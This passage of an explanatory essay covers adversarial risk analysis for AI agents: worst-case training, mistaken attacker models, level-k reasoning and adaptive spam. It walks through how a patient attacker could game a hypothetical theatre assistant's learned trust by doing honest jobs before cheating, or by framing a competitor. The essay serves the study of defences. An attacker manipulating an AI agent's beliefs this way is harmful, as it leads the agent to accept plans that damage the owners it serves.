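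Arce and colleagues also trained networks only on attacked pictures. With a learned attacker, accuracy fell to 59% on clean digits and was only 47% under the PGD attack. Training on equal numbers of attacked and clean pictures gave 96% and 60%. Assuming that every picture is attacked therefore led to lower accuracy even when every picture was attacked. In the theatre example, the assistant would make a similar mistake if it assumed every builder was an informed enemy, although there it would only lose good plans.

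Worst-case training also takes more computing, because the developer has to search for a new attack on every example as the network changes. It prepares the network only for the attacks covered by the search. Adversarially trained reward models had the same limitation, since swaps proposed by another language model still nearly always fooled them. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack absent from training. Their learned attacker is the best evidence, because its training used none of the test attacks. However, all the test attacks made small numerical changes to the input.

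### When the attacker model is wrong

An agent that relies on a model of its attacker can do badly if the model is wrong. Suppose the theatre assistant believes that 0.5% of offers come from attackers when the true share is 10%. It values the gutting plan at 6.6 and accepts it, although owners who receive this plan get −5.9 on average.

Modelling uncertainty about the attacker gives some protection. Naveiro and colleagues tested their probabilistic filter against spammers whose beliefs about being caught differed from the ones it expected, and its accuracy stayed above 87%. A game-theoretic filter that assumed one exact value for those beliefs did worse when the spammers' beliefs were far from that value. When the spammers behaved as expected, the two filters did about equally well, unless the probabilistic filter had allowed for too much uncertainty. The test was fairly gentle, because only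 one of the spammer's beliefs changed and the spammer still added at most one word. The model did not cover spammers who swapped in synonyms.

An agent may be able to learn about its opponent by watching it. Rios Insua and colleagues describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of several opponent models and updates these probabilities after every move. They also show the benefit of modelling the opponent in a repeated game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or holds firm. If only one player yields, that player loses 2 and the other gains 1. If neither yields, both lose 4. Two learners that ignored each other's reasoning settled on a poor outcome. A learner that kept count of its opponent's past moves reached its best outcome, in which it held firm and the opponent yielded.

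But an attacker can manipulate what the agent learns. Suppose the theatre assistant initially believes that 10% of builders are attackers, and that an attacker has a 50% chance of cheating on each job. Each honest job then halves the odds that the builder is an attacker. After four honest jobs the probability is about 0.7%, low enough for the assistant to accept the gutting plan. A patient attacker could do four small jobs well and cheat on the fifth. It could also make the assistant suspect a competitor, for example by making the competitor's good plan look like the work of a known cheat.

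Even an accurate record of past attacks may not reveal who made them. *SHERLOC* (2026) tries to infer an attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims from observed attacks. It finds that more than one answer may fit the same attacks, and that attacks on linear models reveal especially little about the attacker. For instance, the gutting plan could come from a builder paid by a rival theatre or from a dealer who wants the antique fittings. Publishing reviews of builders might deter the builder but not the dealer.

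Designers can compromise between trusting one attacker model and preparing for everything by listing the types of attacker that seem possible and planning for the worst of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) does this for AI systems in finance. Each type of attacker has its own aims and costs and chooses its best attack, and the designer judges a system by the most harmful of these attacks. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the system's design. Unlike a pure worst-case analysis, this approach excludes attacks that would benefit nobody, but it still depends on listing the right types.

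### How far ahead to think

An attacker can model the agent too, as Arce and colleagues advise gray-box attackers to do. To predict the attacker, the agent would then have to predict the attacker's prediction of the agent, and so on without end.

Researchers label the stages of this reasoning by level. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent at all, a level-1 player plans against a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player plans against a level-1 opponent. Banks and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. The bidder, Daphne, thinks that her rival, Apollo, regards her as a level-0 player who bids a random fraction of what the book is worth to her. From this she works out that Apollo will bid 90% of his own valuation. She thinks his valuation lies between $140 and $200 and is most likely $170, and she values the book at $175. She then chooses the bid x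 that maximises

(175 − x) × P(Apollo bids less than x).

Given these beliefs, the best bid is about $156, with an expected profit of about $11.50. Banks and colleagues give $161.67, which has an expected profit of about $10.26.

Each level requires more guesses. Banks and colleagues count five sets of judgements about utilities and probabilities for a level-1 analysis and seven for a level-2 analysis. They suggest stopping when the agent has no more information to draw on, and using a deliberately vague distribution from there. They also cite studies in which people rarely reasoned beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. This is somewhat reassuring about human attackers, but a well-resourced AI attacker might reason much further.

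In the theatre example, reasoning further does not bring back the original danger. An attacker who expects the assistant to be suspicious might send the gutting plan to only 7% of the owners who want preservation. If the assistant predicts this correctly, it puts the probability of preservation at 0.28, values the plan at 6.1 and accepts it. Owners then get 6.1 on average. If the assistant instead expects the attacker to send the plan every time, it rejects the plan and owners get 6 from the honest one. Owners are harmed when the assistant expects the attacker to hold back but the attacker sends the plan every time. It is therefore safer for the assistant to overestimate the attacker than to underestimate it, provided a decent honest plan is available.

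### Is the attacker one more uncertainty?

A Bayesian can treat an attacker's aims as another thing to be uncertain about, although people sometimes describe modelling adversaries as separate from modelling uncertainty. Adversarial risk analysis takes the Bayesian view. Banks and colleagues divide the uncertainty into how events will turn out once everyone has acted, what the opponent wants and believes, and how the opponent makes decisions. For the third kind, an agent might give probabilities of one third each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who plans a single step ahead. The agent then includes all three kinds of uncertainty in one calculation of expected utility.

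The reply is right, but it doesn't help an agent that is uncertain only about values. However many value hypotheses the agent has, it also needs probabilities for who would make the offer in each case. Rios Insua and colleagues call a model misspecified if it ignores an adversary, and they note that older work on robust Bayesian methods deals with random or imprecise contamination of the data, not deliberate changes. Adding random noise to the values of the theatre plans would not have led the assistant to suspect the builder.

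An attacker also differs from most other unknowns, such as the weather, because it reacts to the agent's own rule. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods that let data drift over time do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier. In their repeated game, the spammer added whatever words the latest filter treated as innocent. The next filter stopped treating those words as innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter after that treated them as innocent again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

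The theatre assistant could fall into the same cycle. If it refuses every gutting plan, no rival will pay a builder to propose one, and after a few years its records will show no attacks. If it then took those records as evidence about builders in general, it would conclude that attackers are rare and start accepting gutting plans, which would make the bribes worth paying again. To avoid this, it has to work out how many attacks each rule it might adopt would attract.
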